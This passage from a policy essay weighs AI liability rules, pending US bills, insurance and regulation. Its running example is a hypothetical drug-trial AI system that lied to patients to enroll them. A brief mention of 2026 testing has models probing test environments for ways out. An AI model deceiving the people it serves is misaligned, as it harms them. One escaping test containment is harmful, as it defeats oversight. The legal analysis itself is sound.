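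The SAFE AI Act would cover smaller injuries. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of it on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it was a discussion draft as of December 4 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would probably include deceiving patients. The patients could then collect their $10 million without proving carelessness, but that liability alone would not make the company pay for the catastrophe it risked. Representative Lori Trahan's separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

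Some strict liability proposals still depend on what someone could have foreseen. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that Weil helped design. The bill would make a developer liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If a hospital had run the drug trial using the company's system, jurors affected by hindsight might decide that the hospital should have foreseen the deception, and the developer would then escape liability under the bill.

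Trout would make developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. That could cover a near miss like the drug trial. But someone would have to decide afterward how easily it could have become a catastrophe, which is close to the estimate jurors find so hard.

Leaving the estimate to developers has another drawback, which van der Merwe and colleagues compare to the winner's curse. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the prize. Suppose three companies could each earn $1 billion by deploying the drug-trial system and would have to pay in full for any catastrophe. If they estimate the expected harm at $200 million, $2 billion and $20 billion, only the company with the lowest estimate will deploy. The more the estimates vary, the more likely whoever deploys has underestimated the danger.

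### Standards written in advance

Peters describes a proposal by Jeffrey Rachlinski, who co-wrote the drawbridge study. The jury would decide only whether the company had met a standard of care that existed before the accident, such as a reliable industry custom. If the standard is specific, people who know about the accident can judge this about as well as people who don't.

Suppose a standard in force on June 1 required the $50 million test that would have halved the risk of catastrophe. The patients could then prove carelessness by showing that the company skipped the test, without estimating the risk. If the company ran the test, the law would have to specify how much that protects it from liability.

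Van der Merwe and his co-authors explain that courts currently treat breaking a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but treat obeying one as only evidence of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards also have legal force already, because American courts ask what practice is reasonable and not merely what is common, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

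A full compliance defense would clear any company that met the standard. That company would owe no punitive damages either, so nobody would need N. But the test only halves the risk, and no one would pay for the remaining $1 billion of expected harm.

A compliance defense does more harm when the standard falls behind the research. Suppose researchers publish a second test a month before the company deploys. The test costs $20 million and would halve the remaining risk. That would avert $50 million of expected harm by the lowest expert estimate and $500 million by the middle one, so a jury could easily find it careless to skip the test. But a company with a compliance defense would have no legal reason to run it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that such defenses could "ossify" safety practices while the field still understands AI safety poorly.

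The test incidents of 2026 show how quickly a standard could become outdated. By August 31, Anthropic was asking outside testers to have the model itself probe a test environment for ways out. A standard written in May might well not have required developers to do this. A developer that followed the May standard in October could have ignored everything published in between and still been protected. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said of such rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a market of competing private verifiers.

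*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This protection would not help the drug-trial company, because no customer misused the system.

Other proposals protect developers in return for something weaker than meeting a safety standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 that would protect developers from suits over their software's mistakes if they disclosed how their systems work, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits under new GOP*. The protection would not cover recklessness. Disclosure may help a professional decide whether to use a system, but a developer who was careless without being reckless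 could escape judgment both before and after the harm.

A standard can also be too vague to help. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Unless regulators specified what this duty required, a jury would still have to estimate the risk to decide how much prevention was enough.

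### Good faith and stronger proof

Two older proposals let the jury decide whether the defendant was careless but make it harder for plaintiffs to win. One borrows the business judgment rule from corporate law, under which courts do not second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Peters reports that the psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered a similar standard for tort cases but recommended split trials instead.

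Such a rule could protect the drug-trial company if it sincerely believed the $50 million test was unnecessary, even though the test was worth its cost by every expert's estimate. The usual justification for the rule is also weak here. Shareholders choose to invest, they profit when a risky decision succeeds, and they can spread their money across many companies. The patients had no share in the company's profits, and some joined the trial only because the system lied to them.

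The other proposal would require clear and convincing evidence of carelessness, instead of proof that it was more likely than not. Suppose jurors treat this as a 75 percent threshold, or odds of 3 to 1, and hindsight doubles the odds they give to carelessness. They will then see odds of 3 to 1 in a case that deserves 3 to 2, or 60 percent. The higher threshold clears every defendant who would have been found careless only because of hindsight, but it also clears those whose carelessness was between 50 and 60 percent likely. If the judge has already removed the bias by splitting the trial, the higher threshold clears every defendant whose carelessness was less than 75 percent likely.

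The higher burden would have a much larger effect if it applied to N. Jurors who trust the three experts equally are certain that N is at least $200 million, two-thirds sure that it is at least $2 billion, and one-third sure that it is $20 billion. The patients could prove $2 billion under the ordinary burden but only $200 million under the higher one. Both amounts are far below the experts' average of $7.4 billion. Many states already require clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct that justifies punitive damages, though usually not of the amount.

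Peters expects insurers and manufacturers to welcome reforms that favor defendants. He would first test more even-handed changes, such as requiring unanimous verdicts and letting jurors take notes and ask questions.

### Estimates lodged before release

A legislature could instead keep the estimate but require the company to make it earlier, by filing its figures with a regulator, an auditor or an insurer before June 1. The jury would then start from the filed value of N. Filing early would protect that number from hindsight but not from the company's self-interest.

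Suppose the company privately believes the risk is 0.2 percent but files 0.02 percent. If there is an incident, it will owe $200 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. With a 2 percent chance of an incident, the lie saves the company an expected $36 million. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone will prove the lie, the penalty has to exceed $720 million to make lying unprofitable.

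Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed personal penalties for executives, who would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her proposal is a framework and has not yet been introduced as a bill. Quarterly filing would have helped in the drug-trial case. If a certification had been due on September 30, the executives would have had to vouch for the system twenty days after the nurse's warning.

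But perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, and an executive who files the lowest of several defensible estimates may not have lied. The best evidence of a lie would be an internal memo with a higher figure, so the penalty also gives the company a reason not to write such a memo.

Regulators could check a developer's record on more common events. Suppose it files an estimate of a 1 percent chance of injury for each of 200 independent deployments. If that is right, there should be about two incidents, and the chance of ten or more is below one in 10,000. A regulator that counted ten could fairly penalize the developer without relying on any single accident. But a developer that estimates ordinary accidents well may still be wrong about catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute could learn almost nothing from accuracy on short-term questions about whose long-term estimates to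 trust.

Independent estimators have less reason to understate the risk. In September, leaders of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

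The auditors' independence depends on who hires them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let AI companies pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the pay did not depend on the results. That would stop a company from paying for a low estimate of risk, but the company could still choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators itself.

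Evaluators also need the information the company has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on November 30 that the law require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and that independent evaluators work inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Those evaluators might be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster they missed but might never notice a useful system they delayed.

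An evaluation may not produce a value for N. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could seek to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. An evaluator who reported that a model fell short of that threshold would not tell a jury whether the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was 0.02 percent or 2 percent. To give the jury that estimate, the law would have to require evaluators to report the probability and size of the harm from each pathway.

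The liability rule affects how accurately an insurance premium reflects the risk. Under negligence, the insurer charges for the chance that its customer will lose in court. If it expects plaintiffs to win half the time, it will price a 0.2 percent chance of harm as if it were 0.1 percent. Strict liability largely removes that discount. Trout adds that compulsory insurance turns a very uncertain later cost into a certain earlier one, so even developers that dismiss the danger have to pay for it.

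Premiums have limits as evidence of N, though, especially if the law caps liability. Trout would cap it because he thinks uncapped premiums would be prohibitive, and he doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. If the policy covered punitive damages, the insurer would also be predicting the jury's award, so jurors who relied on the premium would be relying partly on a prediction of their own decision. Rule 411 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using liability insurance to prove negligence, so the patients would also have to persuade the judge that they were offering the premium only to show the size of the risk.

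Insurance may do more good by prompting inspections. Trout describes a mutual insurer of American nuclear plants that requires its members to join the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In one case, a power company had ignored warnings, and the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

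### Who should make the estimate, and when

Weil wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance, while van der Merwe and his co-authors would choose regulation if they had to choose. They disagree partly about who can better estimate the risk. Weil argues that regulators must estimate it earlier than juries and with less information, and that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it. In his 2025 article, he adds that liability can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because it scales with the risk that actual injuries reveal.

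This argument is strong for compensation, because nobody has to forecast the patients' $10 million loss once it has happened, and the company can use its own expertise to avoid the loss. The argument is much weaker for N, because jurors cannot tell from the injuries how likely the catastrophe was, and they may not count the incident itself as evidence of what the company should have foreseen.

Liability does cost less to administer than regulation. If 100 companies deploy a system like this one, a regulator must assess all 100, while courts assess only the two or so that have an incident. If each estimate costs $1 million, the regulator spends about $98 million more. But that is small if each deployment carries $2 billion of expected harm, and the regulator can stop a deployment that looks too dangerous.

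Van der Merwe and his co-authors question whether judges and juries have the technical knowledge to judge a developer's care, though expert witnesses can help if the plaintiffs can find independent ones. They acknowledge that regulators will also know less than developers, and that courts can adapt to new technology case by case. But a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and most viable claims settle first. If the drug-trial company settled, no jury would estimate N, and other developers would learn little about how a court would have judged the size of the risk the company took.

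A regulator is better placed than a jury to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, if it has access to the system and people who understand it. It can order a missing test while the result can still change the decision, whereas experts at a trial have to argue about what the test would have shown. It also often needs a less precise estimate. A regulator may still underestimate a danger that has not yet caused harm, or make a good estimate and fail to act on it, as the FAA arguably did with the 737 MAX. Ramakrishnan proposes that either government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts make sure that developers investigate the risks properly.

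Weil's own proposal also relies on an estimate made in advance. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. An insurer would decide before release whether the risk was acceptable, much as a regulator would, but it would have no financial reason to count losses above the limit of its policy.
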